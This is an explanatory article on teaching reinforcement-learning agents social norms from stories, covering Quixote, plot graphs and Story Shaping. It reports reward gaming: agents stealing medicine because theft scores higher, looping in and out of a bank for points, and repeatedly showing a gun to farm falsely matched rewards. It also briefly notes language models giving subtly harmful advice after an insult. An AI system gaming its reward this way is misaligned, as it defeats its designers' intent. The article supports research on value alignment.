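# Normative priors learned from stories and used to guide reinforcement-learning agents

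## What a normative prior is and why researchers look for norms in stories

A normative prior is a model, trained in advance and independently of any one task, that steers an artificial agent toward the behavior a society expects. The idea grew out of work that Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, then both computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began around 2016. They wanted to extract social norms from stories and teach them to reinforcement-learning agents. Such an agent tries actions, receives a numerical score, and learns over many attempts which actions raise it. The score usually measures only task performance, so an agent can score very well while behaving in ways that nobody around it would tolerate.

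*Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) describes a simulated town where an agent has to fetch strong medicine from a pharmacy and carry it home. A person would get a prescription from a doctor, withdraw money at the bank and pay. An agent rewarded only for getting the medicine home will tend to steal it, since theft takes the fewest actions. *How to train a robot to be nice* (everwas, 2016) quotes a passage from the pair's other paper of that winter, in which a robot earns a large reward for the medicine and loses a little for every action. As an invented example, the medicine might earn 100 points and each action lose 1. If buying takes thirty actions and stealing takes twelve, buying scores 70 and stealing scores 88, because no term in the reward covers theft.

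### Reinforcement learning in brief

Researchers usually write a problem like this as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The first two are a set of states $S$ (where the agent stands, what it carries) and a set of actions $A$. A transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function $R$ assigns a number to each pair of state and action. The last part is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward thirty steps away counts for about 4% of its original value and one twelve steps away for about 28%, so discounting alone would favor the thief.

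"Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. This assumption is awkward for stories, where an event often depends on something that happened many pages earlier.

What the agent learns is a policy, written $\pi$: a rule that picks an action in each state. Harrison and Riedl's agents find one by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, with reward $r$ and new state $s'$, the estimate moves a little:

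$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The bracketed term is the error, which is the reward just received plus the best the agent now expects from $s'$, minus its previous estimate. Early in training the agent acts mostly at random to try actions it has no useful estimates for, and later it mostly takes the action with the highest $Q$. If the agent happens to steal the medicine during the random phase and gets home with it, that one success is enough to start raising the estimates along that route.

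Some later work uses actor-critic methods, which train two neural networks. The actor gives each available action a probability, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic estimated and less likely when they turn out worse.

Much of that later work also takes place in text games, where a program describes a room in words and the agent answers with a short command such as "go west". The agent reads only about its current room and the immediate effects of its last command, so it has to choose using that information and what it remembers. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, therefore treat a text game as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, which adds a set of observations and the probability of each one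 given the hidden state. They preferred words to the usual grid of squares because whether people find an action acceptable often depends on how it is described.

### What counts as normative

In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) define normative behavior as behavior that conforms to the norms and contracts a society expects its members to follow. Non-normative behavior departs from those expectations, though it may well follow other values. The 2021 paper narrows the definition to the norms of a specific group and treats the study of norms as descriptive, meaning that it records what the group approves of without arguing that the group is right.

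A normative act can be wrong. A shop clerk in a segregated town who turned black customers away was following the norms of his time and place. Breaking a norm can also be admirable, and Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil, We Should Teach It* gives the example of Robin Hood, a criminal who is the hero of his story. Norms also go out of date. When Frazier and colleagues drew training sentences from a children's comic strip that had run since the 1940s, they kept only installments from 1995 onward because the conventions in it had changed so much. The goal is the modest one of learning typical behavior, and Riedl told Vice that with enough stories a system could "find that average behavior".

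Norms differ from personal preferences because a group shares them. A patient at home may want his medicine ten minutes sooner, and a system that learned only from his wishes would have a reason to jump the queue, even though the people in the queue share a norm against it.

The literature uses these terms loosely. Paper titles refer to "human values" and "value-aligned" agents, but the experiments mostly test conformity to what one group expects. Frazier and colleagues do identify the group, saying that the comic strip they use reflects Western, specifically American, norms.

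### How a prior can steer an agent

In statistics, a prior is what one believes before seeing the data. The term is used more loosely here, but the model likewise forms its judgments before the agent starts its task. Frazier and colleagues thought such a prior might replace learning from human examples or, more likely, make that learning easier.

Separating the prior from the task also lets the designer write a reward for the task alone. In a simulated post office, one of Al Nahian and colleagues' examples, the designer can give the agent this *environmental reward* for each form it stamps. A separate *normative reward*, based on a model's rating of how normative each action is, covers whether the agent also helps a customer.

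The difficulty is in combining the two. *Reward shaping* changes the reward the agent learns from, so the result depends on the size of the penalty. A 10-point penalty still leaves theft worth 78 points against 70 for paying, so the agent goes on stealing, while a 30-point penalty makes it pay for the medicine. Al Nahian and colleagues warn that the two rewards may be on different scales, and that adding them can produce an agent that is neither normative nor able to finish its task. With *policy shaping*, the agent still learns from the unchanged task reward, but at every step a second source of advice re-ranks its options before it picks one. "Take the pills" can then rank below "join the queue" even though the theft is still worth 88 points.

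Either way, the prior has to work on material outside its training set. *Zero-shot transfer* means using the model on a new kind of material without further training. *Few-shot transfer* means first training it a little more on a small labeled sample of that material. The zero-shot case is harder and matters more in practice because, as Frazier and colleagues point out, a new task is unlikely to come with labels for which actions are acceptable.

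### The 2016 hypothesis

Riedl and Harrison (2016) proposed the hypothesis behind this line of work, which is that a machine able to follow a society's stories could pick up the values its members share but seldom spell out. They presented it in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* at a workshop in Phoenix in February 2016.

Few people could write out the rules for behaving in a pharmacy, yet nearly everyone follows them, and on this view people tacitly include the same rules in whatever they write. R&D World's *Reading Robots May Learn Society's Ways* quotes the paper's list of what stories contain, which is common knowledge, social protocols, proper and improper behavior, and ways of coping with adversity. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, calls the larger aim "machine enculturation". He argues that humanity has no user manual to scan into a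 computer but does have its collected fiction, in which protagonists act out their culture's values in everything from eating at a restaurant to saving the world. Stories can also state what a character is thinking, which nobody can learn from watching behavior.

The hypothesis depends on the system being able to read and understand stories. In 2016 that was out of reach for real fiction, as Riedl acknowledged in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, so he and Harrison used very plain stories that were closer to explanations. He gave an example in Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016): John walks to the bank, John withdraws the money, John stands in line. Even in stories this simple, he said, people tend to tell what *should* happen. They leave out the robbery without being asked, because it isn't how one picks up a prescription.

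Researchers look for norms in stories largely because they see problems with the obvious alternative, a list of rules. Riedl and Harrison object that programmers cannot enumerate everything an agent must avoid. Frazier and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Nate Soares, argue more strongly that an open world contains infinitely many undesirable outcomes, and that a capable agent can defeat the intent of a set of rules without breaking any of them. If the rules forbid stealing, cutting in line becomes the fastest permitted way to reach the counter. If they forbid that too, the agent will find another shortcut.

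The other alternative is to let the agent learn from people doing the task properly. One common method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward that would explain their recorded behavior. Such recordings are hard to collect. Harrison and Riedl (2016) note in *Learning From Stories* that they typically have to be complete runs through the agent's own environment, so whoever provides them must know how that environment works, while a storyteller doesn't need to. Harrison told WABE that instilling values this way would take a great many demonstrations, whereas stories are plentiful. Frazier and colleagues add that lessons from demonstrations generalize poorly beyond the recorded situation, and that an agent that learns while it operates may do harm until it has finished learning.

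By 2019 the group had also objected that people find it hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. A recording of someone buying medicine shows neither theft nor juggling, and a learner cannot tell from the recording alone that people condemn theft but merely have no reason to juggle. A story can describe a character doing something bad and what happens to him afterward.

This is a good argument, but it fits the 2016 work badly, because plain accounts of how an errand goes leave out theft, just as a demonstration does. In remarks reproduced in a GreaterWrong link post on the paper, Riedl acknowledged that Quixote, the system he and Harrison had built, had not learned the lesson "do not steal" and "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating its stories. The argument fits *Goofus & Gallant* much better, because that comic strip, which the group turned to in 2019, sets one boy's bad behavior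 beside another's good behavior.

### Doubts about stories as a source

Riedl himself raises some of the best objections to learning norms from stories. People write stories for other people, so they skip what everyone knows, jump around in time, and include actions a given agent cannot perform. He also writes that, in a sense, every story interesting enough to tell is an outlier. A newspaper report of a bank robbery, for example, covers what made it different from others and omits what all bank robberies have in common.

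That is in tension with what he told Science Friday the same month, which was that a machine reading a whole society's fiction would pick up the most frequent patterns, and that these tend to be the values the society cherishes. How often something appears in fiction also depends on what people enjoy hearing about. The host, Ira Flatow, used television as an example, saying a machine that learned from it would conclude that life is mostly shooting. Riedl replied that antiheroes are a small minority of everything a culture produces, and that hand-picking stories risks accidentally reinforcing certain behaviors. He was firmer in a Vice article, saying that if a culture's stories are available, all of them should be included. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, interviewed for the same article, thought some filtering was unavoidable and called the choice of stories a political question.

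In practice, the group followed Moreno's approach. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025), Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, including Riedl and Harrison, argue that text scraped from the web carries the biases of online communities and that crowdsourced text often comes from non-experts. They prefer a small body of stories written to teach children how to behave. They concede that this limits them to fewer than a thousand comics and a label with only two values, normative or not.

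*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) raises a different worry, that stories may lack the detail to describe something as intricate as driving a car. Harrison and Riedl have a partial answer, since reinforcement learning can fill the gaps. A story need only mention going into the store, and the agent works out the individual steps by trial and error. But many driving norms concern the details that stories leave out, such as how closely to follow another car or when to let someone merge. A reward given only for the events a story names provides no guidance on these details.

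Early claims for the method were modest. In Georgia Tech's 2016 announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl called the method a primitive first step, best suited to robots with a limited purpose. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots* reported that the method worked best on jobs very similar to those in its stories.

### Four things to take from a story

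Quixote (2016) took a sequence of events from its stories and rewarded the agent for advancing through a plot the stories allowed. In 2019, Frazier and colleagues trained a classifier to label sentences describing actions as normative or non-normative, and in 2021 much the same team used it to steer agents in text games. *Story Shaping* (2023) takes a picture of a world from a single story and rewards the agent for making its own world resemble that picture. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that language models fine-tuned on stories about people take on traits of the characters most like the helpful assistant the models normally play. In one experiment, the trait was giving subtly harmful advice after an insult.

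## How Quixote turns crowdsourced stories into a reward

Quixote gets its model of how an errand normally goes from an older program, Scheherazade, which Boyang Li built at Georgia Tech under Riedl's supervision. Scheherazade makes up stories about familiar situations, such as a date at the movies, so it needs a model of what usually happens in them. Programmers used to write such models by hand. In *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues mention a simple model of restaurant behavior that took 87 rules and a game about a prom that took 5,000. They instead paid strangers on the internet to describe the situation and had a program work out the model from the descriptions. Harrison and Riedl later turned that model into a reward.

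### From stories to a plot graph

The storytellers are workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each gets a short description of a situation and a cast of named characters. In *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence*, Li (2015) describes paying between 60 cents and a dollar for a story of 10 to 20 sentences. He asked workers to describe one activity with one verb in each sentence, use names instead of pronouns, write in the past tense, and tell the complete story from beginning to end. In one of the bank robbery stories, John shows the teller, Sally, his gun and leaves with the money. Sally then calls the police, who arrest him.

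Sixty people will describe a robbery in different words, so Scheherazade groups sentences with similar meanings into clusters, each of which becomes one *event*. In Li's version, two sentences count as similar if their words and grammar are alike and they come at about the same point in their stories. Position helps separate events that sound alike. For example, a couple at the movies may wait in line for tickets and later for popcorn. Scheherazade discards sentences that fit no cluster.

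This step is far from perfect. When Li sorted the robbery sentences by hand, about 23% belonged to no event. Measured against his hand-made clusters, the program's best robbery clusters scored 0.85 for precision and 0.59 for recall. The program seldom grouped sentences about different events, but it often failed to group sentences about the same event.

Scheherazade then looks for two kinds of relation between events. One is *precedence*, which means that one event has to come before another. To find these relations, the program measures how far the order of two events departs from chance in the stories that mention both. Suppose 10 stories mention both that John sees Sally and that he approaches her, and in 7 of them he sees her first. A fair coin tossed 10 times gives fewer than 7 heads about 83% of the time, and the program uses that figure as its confidence in the ordering. Li's robbery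 graph has a cutoff of 75%, so the program would accept this ordering but reject one found in only 6 of 10 stories (62%). A later step can restore some rejected relations if they make the graph match the stories better.

A *mutual exclusion* relation means that two events never happen in the same story. The program looks for pairs of events where the presence of one predicts the absence of the other strongly enough to pass a threshold. *Choose Your Own Sociocultural Training Adventure* (2013), an article by DARPA, the US military research agency that funded the project, lists some exclusions from the robbery stories. For instance, John either pulls a gun or hands over a note, and he either escapes or gets caught.

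The events and the two sets of relations make up the *plot graph*, usually written $G = \langle E, P, M \rangle$, where $E$ is the set of events, $P$ the precedence relations and $M$ the mutual exclusion relations. Some events may be optional. Harrison and Riedl took the method from *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, which Li, Riedl and two colleagues published in 2013.

Li tested the robbery graph by having Scheherazade generate new stories from it and asking people to edit them until they made sense. The editors deleted 0.76 events per generated story, compared with 0.30 per human-written story and 2.29 per story made of randomly chosen events. They moved events 4.88 times per generated story, compared with 0.57 times per human-written story. The generated stories were nearly twice as long, which explains only part of the difference in moves. So the graph captured which events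 go together fairly well but their order less well, although Li thought some of the moves were a matter of taste.

### From the graph to a tree

A plot graph is a compact set of constraints. To reward an agent for following a story, Quixote uses a *trajectory tree* to determine which events could come next, given everything that has happened so far.

In a small robbery example, John enters the bank, either shows a gun or hands over a note, takes the money, and leaves. The tree starts with a node for entering and splits into a gun branch and a note branch. Each branch has its own nodes for taking the money and leaving, because a node stands for the whole history that led to it. The five events therefore become seven nodes. Trees from real plot graphs grow much faster, since any two events without a fixed order produce a branch for each order. The plot graph for Pharmacy World, the simulated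 town where the agent has to fetch medicine, has 13 events, which yield 213 stories and a tree of 827 nodes.

The events in the tree are still clusters of English sentences, while the agent acts through a fixed list of commands in a simulated world. Harrison and Riedl connect the two with word2vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector), so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. Quixote adds up the vectors of all the words in a sentence, and does the same for the short English label on each action. It then calculates

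$$\text{sim}(E,A) = \frac{1}{n_E}\sum_{e \in E}\cos(e,A)$$

where $E$ is the event, $n_E$ is the number of sentences in its cluster, $e$ is the vector of one of those sentences and $A$ is the vector of the action's label. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If an event has three sentences whose cosines with the label "John shows Sally the gun" are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the similarity is their average, 0.8. Any action that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a match for the event. Quixote then deletes from every plot the events that match no action.

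Adding up word vectors discards word order. Li's robbery graph contains both "John gives Sally bag" and "Sally gives John bag", which have exactly the same vector even though who gives the bag to whom matters in a robbery.

### Why the agent has to keep its place in the story

Quixote rewards the agent whenever it performs an action that matches one of the next events in the tree, and moves the agent's position to that event. In Robbery World, a simulated bank holdup, the reward is 2 points multiplied by the similarity between the action and the event. The agent loses 1 point for every other action.

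Suppose there were no tree, and entering and leaving the bank, which both appear in the stories, always earned 2 points each. An agent could then collect points forever by walking in and out. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Harrison and Riedl used for the robbery, this would be worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ points. A six-event robbery at 2 points per event, with no wasted steps, would be worth only about 9.4 points, and then the episode would end. The best policy would therefore be to keep walking in and out, and Q-learning would learn it.

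With the tree, entering earns 2 points once and moves the agent to the node for "John entered the bank". If John then walks out, he loses a point because leaving is not one of the next events. He loses another if he walks back in, because he has already passed that event in the plot. Leaving earns points only after he has the money, when it is the next event on his branch.

The agent's state has to include its position in the tree. If the state recorded only that John is standing outside the bank, Q-learning would have a single value for "enter" there, even though entering is rewarded on the first visit and not on the second. Including the tree node makes the two visits different states, so "enter" can have a different value in each. This also addresses the fact that stories are not Markovian, since a node carries the history that the next event depends on.

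The tree makes the problem bigger, because the number of states grows in proportion to the number of nodes and the agent has to explore every branch during training. Harrison and Riedl accept this because training happens in advance and should be necessary only once per environment. The tree also splits the task into pieces, since the agent only has to find the best way from its current event to one of the next ones.

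### Pharmacy World

The first test used the medicine errand, set in Pharmacy World, a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent can buy strong drugs with money and a prescription, or weak drugs with money alone, and it can also steal. To get a prescription, it needs an examination at the clinic or the doctor's office, and each examination has a 25% chance of failing.

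Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph for this world and linked its events to the simulation by hand, although Li had already collected 69 crowdsourced stories about buying medicine. The experiment therefore tested the reward but not the extraction of a plot graph from stories. The base reward for each new event in the tree was 10 points multiplied by the share of stories in which that event occurs, on the theory that storytellers include important events more often. The agent lost 1 point in all other states. It trained for 200,000 episodes, each an attempt at the errand.

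The agent learned to buy the drugs. It goes to the clinic for an examination, withdraws money at the bank, pays for the strong drugs at the pharmacy and goes home. If the clinic doesn't give it a prescription, it stops at the doctor's office after the bank and tries again. If that fails too, which should happen about once in 16 attempts, it buys the weak drugs instead. All three routes are among the 213 stories. The paper reports no comparison with an agent rewarded only for getting the drugs, so it doesn't show that the agent would have stolen them without Quixote, though that is a fairly safe prediction.

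However, stealing is missing from the tree, so the agent loses only 1 point for it, the same as for a step to the left. Suppose the honest route passes through eight events worth an average of 7.5 points each, for a total of 60, while a thief gets 10 points for leaving the house and nothing after that. The honest agent is 50 points ahead, but it loses one point for every extra unrewarded step on the way to the clinic and the bank. If the detour takes more than 50 extra steps, stealing earns more points, so an agent given the same stories would steal if the town were large enough.

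Harrison and Riedl acknowledge part of this problem. They say that the value of 10 probably suits only this environment, and they leave finding a way to set it automatically to future work. Vice quotes a warning from their other paper of that winter that "extreme circumstances" could still produce "psychotic-appearing behavior". The example above suggests that the circumstances need not be very extreme, and that a long walk to the bank might be enough.

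### Robbery World

Robbery World was the more complete test because its stories came from a crowd. It has John the robber, Sally the teller and the police, along with a cash register, a bag, a note, two guns and the money. A single policy controls all the characters, choosing one of 97 possible actions at a time. An episode ends when John leaves with the money, the police arrest him or someone kills him.

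The 60 stories came from Li's earlier work. Cleaning them up produced about 350,000 plots, most of which differed only in the order of a few events. Harrison and Riedl trained each policy for 500,000 episodes.

They also trained two policies without any stories. One earned its reward for reaching any ending, and it found the shortest route, in which the police arrive immediately and arrest John before he has taken anything. The other earned its reward only if John got away with the money. In that version John walks in, opens the cash register, takes the money and walks out, without dealing with Sally or the police. Neither matches a plot from the stories. The first skips all the events that come before the end of the tree, and the second fails because in every story John deals with Sally or the police.

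With stories, the outcome depended on how events were matched to actions. Harrison and Riedl first matched them by hand to see how Quixote would perform if its language processing were perfect, and the resulting policy followed one of the training plots. They then tried automatic matching at three thresholds.

| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 |
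| 0.7 | 52 | 117 |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 |

A strict threshold leaves few plots because fewer events match an action. Quixote deletes the unmatched events, and thousands of plots become identical. Deleting events shrinks the tree, which would be enormous with 350,000 plots, but it can also remove important parts of the story. At a threshold of 0.8, none of the police's actions matched anything, so the agent learned a robbery in which the police never appear.

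At 0.7 the behavior was close to that of the hand-matched version. Quixote still found no match for Sally taking the money out of the register or for the police arriving, but the agent did both anyway, presumably because later events that were rewarded were impossible without them. Harrison and Riedl had hoped reinforcement learning would fill gaps like these.

With the threshold at 0.6, John kept showing Sally his gun because "John shows Sally the gun" now matched many unrelated events. Robbery World has no sensible action for the plot event "John sees Sally", but some action still scored above 0.6 and became its match. With enough false matches like this, John can show the gun, collect a reward, move to the next event and collect another reward for showing the gun again. The tree stops an agent from collecting twice for the same event, but it doesn't stop one action from matching several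 events in a row.

Weighting rewards by similarity hardly makes poor matches less attractive, though that was its purpose. A match at 0.6 earns 1.2 points and a perfect match earns 2, while any other action loses a point. An agent choosing between a false match and an unrewarded step toward a true one therefore often has reason to prefer the false match.

### Typical behavior and acceptable behavior

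Harrison and Riedl call a policy successful if it is *consistent*, meaning its best sequence of actions corresponds to one of the plots used for training. All the policies trained on stories were consistent, including the one with the gun, which Harrison and Riedl admit most people would probably find unnatural.

This is a weak test. The agent gets reward only for moving along the training plots, so a policy that collects the reward well will tend to be consistent whatever the plots contain. The plots also change with the threshold, and at 0.8 the agent only had to match one of three, all without police. Nobody checked the policies against stories held back from training, and the paper reports no human ratings of the robberies. The test does show that the reward has an effect, since both policies without stories failed it.

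It also gives strange results as a test of norms. It counts the policies in which John robs the bank at gunpoint as successes, and the policy in which the police catch him before he takes any money as a failure, because that policy skips the plot events that lead up to the arrest. This scoring suits video games, the robbery paper's main intended use, where a designer may want a convincing bank robber, but it provides no evidence that an agent has learned how to behave.

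The problem is that "expect" has two meanings. People expect a bank robber to bring a gun, meaning they predict he will, but when they expect a customer to pay, they would also object if he didn't. Behavior that fits a prediction is *typical*, and behavior that nobody would object to is *acceptable*. A plot graph records what storytellers typically include. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues went directly from typical to acceptable when they wrote that a script describes how people expect common situations to unfold and thus captures social and cultural norms.

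This is mostly harmless for a trip to the pharmacy, because the typical trip is also an acceptable one. Riedl told Science Friday that people asked for simple stories tend to tell what *should* happen. That is true of errands, but not of everything people can tell a simple story about. For example, Li's nine collections include the robbery stories and a set about a wife who catches her husband having an affair.

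Something can also be acceptable, or even required, and still rarely appear in stories. Li found that people leave out obvious steps even after he told them not to. In accounts of a restaurant visit, they tended to mention either finding a table or sitting down, since one implies the other. In Pharmacy World, the reward for an event depends on how often stories include it, so a duty that everyone takes for granted would earn very little. In the robbery collection, for example, waiting in line appears in only 6 of the 60 stories, so the Pharmacy World formula would give it 1 point out of a possible 10. Robbers may have little reason to wait, but people could just as easily leave out an honest customer's wait.

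Harrison and Riedl reply that the stories mark out a space of acceptable behavior. Quixote only has to keep the agent inside that space, whereas inverse reinforcement learning is used to explain the examples. The agent doesn't have to copy any particular story, even the most common one. It can choose whichever plot suits its surroundings, including an unusual one, as long as the plot graph allows it. In Pharmacy World, it may visit the bank before or after the clinic, and switch to weak drugs when it has to.

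This addresses the concern that the agent would just imitate the average customer. It doesn't show that everything inside the space is acceptable, because that depends entirely on what the storytellers were asked to describe. The two papers also call it a space of "believable" behaviors, which is clearly the better term for Robbery World.

The space also doesn't distinguish between actions that fall outside it. Suppose an old man drops his cane in front of the agent on its way to the pharmacy. If no story mentions a cane, the agent loses 1 point for picking it up, the same as for stealing his wallet. The agent therefore has a reason to stay on the path but no way to tell a kind detour from a cruel one. This is the practical meaning of Riedl's comment, quoted in the link post on GreaterWrong, that Quixote merely prefers not to steal.

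### What a new task costs

A trajectory tree covers only one situation. For the pharmacy, Quixote stores a set of plots in which paying comes before going home, and the values the agent has learned for positions in those plots. It does not store a general rule such as "pay before you leave". In a supermarket, the same agent would have no tree to follow, although most of the relevant norms are the same.

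Each new task therefore needs its own stories, plot graph, tree and training. Li estimates that 60 to 80 stories, costing $36 to $80 in total, are enough for a situation with 40 to 50 events. Someone also has to describe the situation, name the characters and correct minor mistakes by hand. The quality of the stories is harder to guarantee, however. About half of the sentences Li collected about wedding proposals, and 42% of those about making coffee, belonged to no recognizable event. The automatic clusters for both were much less accurate than those for the robbery. Li had fewer than 40 stories for each and thought that more would probably help.

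The method may not suit some situations. According to DARPA, Scheherazade works for topics where people generally agree on the main events, even if they disagree about the order. Li adds that the system cannot identify events that happen more than once. This is a serious limit for learning norms, because many of them apply every time an occasion comes up. For example, a hospital robot should clean its hands before each patient, but a plot graph would include that step only once.

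At a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Use of Machine Learning for Privacy Ethics*, Riedl said that collections of stories about a single topic make learning easier but are hard to create and can become a bottleneck. *Story Shaping* later reduced the requirement to one story per task. Riedl also told the workshop that different cultures will need different agents, so even the trip to the pharmacy might need a new set of stories in another country.

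## How Story Shaping rewards an agent for matching a single story

Xiangyu Peng, Christopher Cui and three colleagues at Georgia Tech published *Story Shaping* in 2023. It needs only one story, whereas Quixote needed dozens. The designer writes a few sentences about how a person would do the task, and the agent earns extra reward whenever a fact about its world comes to match one in the story. For a text game about getting to work in the morning, the story was a single sentence in which the narrator wakes up, eats a Pop-Tart, takes a shower and starts work.

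### From a story to a set of triples

The method turns the story into a *knowledge graph*, which is a set of facts written as ⟨subject, relation, object⟩ triples. A program finds the verb in each sentence and works out who did the action, to what, and where. From "I drink coffee in the kitchen" it produces ⟨You, DRINK, coffee⟩ and ⟨You, in, kitchen⟩. The DRINK triple records that the action happened and stands in for its consequences, since the program doesn't work them all out.

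The agent builds a second graph as it plays. Most of the experiments used Q\*BERT, an agent from *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (2020). At each step, Q\*BERT asks a small language model questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?" and stores the answers in this graph as triples. Q\*BERT already used the graph as its memory of the game, and Story Shaping also compares it with the graph of the story.

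### The reward

At each step $t$, the agent learns from the reward

$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\, r^s_t + \beta\, r^e_t$$

where $r_t$ is the environmental reward, meaning the game's own score. The story reward is $r^s_t = n\rho$. Here $n$ is the number of triples that the agent has just added to its graph and that also appear in the story's graph, and $\rho$ is a fixed positive amount per match. The exploration reward $r^e_t$, borrowed from Q\*BERT, encourages the agent to discover facts it has not had in its graph before. It is written $\Delta(G_{\text{global}} - G_t)$, the change in the difference between all the triples from earlier steps and the current graph. The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the two bonuses.

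Suppose the agent is in the kitchen and types "drink coffee". This adds ⟨You, DRINK, coffee⟩ to its graph. The story's graph contains the same triple, so $n = 1$ and the agent earns $\alpha\rho$. Both graphs also contain ⟨You, in, kitchen⟩, but the agent earns nothing for it at this step because it added that triple earlier. For the same reason, it earns nothing for drinking a second cup.

The weights matter as much here as the size of the penalty did for the medicine thief. In the morning game, winning earns 5 points, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent takes about 7 steps to win without the story and about 16 with it. At the start of the game, a win is worth about 2.7 points if it comes at step 7 and 1.0 if it comes at step 16, so the detour lowers its value by about 1.6 points. If the Pop-Tart comes at step 5 and the shower at step 10 (invented timings), each must earn about 1.6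 points to make the detour worthwhile, ignoring exploration. The paper gives no values for $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\rho$.

Designers often want a bonus that speeds up learning without changing the best policy. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) uses the standard form, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ assigns a value to every state. The agent loses on leaving a valuable state whatever it gained by entering, so the bonus never makes a detour worthwhile. The best policy for the game alone skips breakfast, so Story Shaping needs a bonus that does make detours worthwhile.

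### What the triples leave out

Story Shaping discards the order of events. Peng's team reasoned that many events can happen in any order, and that the agent will learn by trial and error when order matters. In their shopping game, for example, play ends as soon as the player has the clothes, so the agent can only try them on before then.

This works when the game enforces the order, but many social norms about order have no such enforcement. For example, customers are expected to pay before they leave with the goods, but paying afterward produces the same triples and the same story reward. Quixote's tree would reward only the sequence in its stories.

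The graph also cannot represent prohibitions. *A Mixture-of-Experts Approach to Few-Shot Task Transfer in Open-Ended Text Worlds* (Cui, Peng and Riedl, 2024) gives the story behind one of its agents, a thief who avoids a priest because a knight is nearby, stays out of the dungeon, and fights only when he has the advantage. The events that earn him reward are all things to take or people to hit, and none involve keeping away from the priest or the dungeon. A story about someone who finds a wallet and doesn't steal it would have the same problem, since the formula has bonuses for matches but no penalties.

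Because Story Shaping has no penalties, it tolerates stories that don't fit the game. If the story mentions coffee and the game has none, the coffee triple never appears in the agent's graph and the agent misses one bonus. If the story skips the walk from the bedroom to the kitchen, the agent finds the way by itself. However, triples have to be identical to count, so misnaming an object in the story has the same effect as inventing one. A story with enough wrong names would leave the agent with little more than the game score and the exploration bonus.

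### Three everyday games

The main experiment used games that a player can win quickly or in a more human way. In *9:05*, a phone call wakes a man and sends him to work, and he can leave immediately or get ready first. In *Shopping*, the player buys clothes, and the story adds getting a coupon and trying the clothes on. In *See Doctor*, the player needs medicine, and the story includes hot water, a shower, a visit to the doctor and a prescription. For each game, Peng's team trained one Q\*BERT agent with the story and one without it, then tested each agent 20 times.

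| Game | Win rate, with / without story | Average steps, with / without | Commonsense score, with / without | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | 100% / 100% | 16.30 / 7.25 | 3.90 / 0.40 | 4 |
| Shopping | 100% / 100% | 12.35 / 6.30 | 3.70 / 0.90 | 4 |
| See Doctor | 95% / 95% | 19.15 / 14.30 | 6.70 / 0.70 | 8 |

The story cost the agents no wins, though it about doubled the number of steps in the first two games.

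The commonsense scores, which look like the strongest result, are close to circular. The main text of *Story Shaping* defines the score as the total intrinsic reward, which is the reward the agent trained on. An appendix describes a separate scoring system for the tests, but it awards 2 points for each of a few events taken from the story. In *9:05*, these are eating the Pop-Tart and using the shower. Under either description, a high score shows that the agent learned to do what it was rewarded for, but not whether other people would find that behavior sensible.

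The main remaining evidence is human judgment. Thirty people recruited online read transcripts from both agents and chose the one that showed more common sense, including knowledge of social norms. In *9:05*, 64% chose the agent with the story and 9% chose the one without. The figures were 67% and 8% in *Shopping*, and 54% and 23% in *See Doctor*, where the difference was not significant. The rest called it a tie.

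These percentages correspond to only 7 judgments against 1, 8 against 1 and 7 against 3, with three ties per game. An exact two-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for *9:05* and 0.04 for *Shopping*, both weaker than the levels in the paper (below 0.05 and below 0.01). The three games together give 22 against 5, which would be unlikely by chance, so the preference is probably real. But at least ten people judged each pair of transcripts, so there can have been only one pair per game, and the participants were comparing six particular runs.

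Much of the behavior compared was also habit rather than norm. For example, people don't object when a shopper ignores a coupon. The clearest norm in the three games is getting a prescription before buying medicine. The game that includes it had the weakest result, but with 13 judgments that could easily be chance.

The Story Shaping experiments did not include an agent rewarded directly for the Pop-Tart and the shower, although a designer could write those rewards in a couple of lines of code. Cui, Peng and Riedl (2023) later wrote rewards of this kind by hand for a thief and an adventurer in *Thespian*. They called the result equivalent to Story Shaping and chose it because it gave them more control over the experiments. The story adds convenience, and perhaps details the designer wouldn't have thought to list.

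### Thieves and thugs

The second experiment tested whether different stories produce recognizably different characters. It used a map in LIGHT, a fantasy world for text games, where the player can act freely before finishing in a meadow. In the adventurer's story, he arms himself and takes treasure from a dungeon. The thief takes gold bars from a manor and a sack of gold from a sermon hall, while the bum takes only the donations from the town square. The thug tracks down and kills a watchmaker who cheated him.

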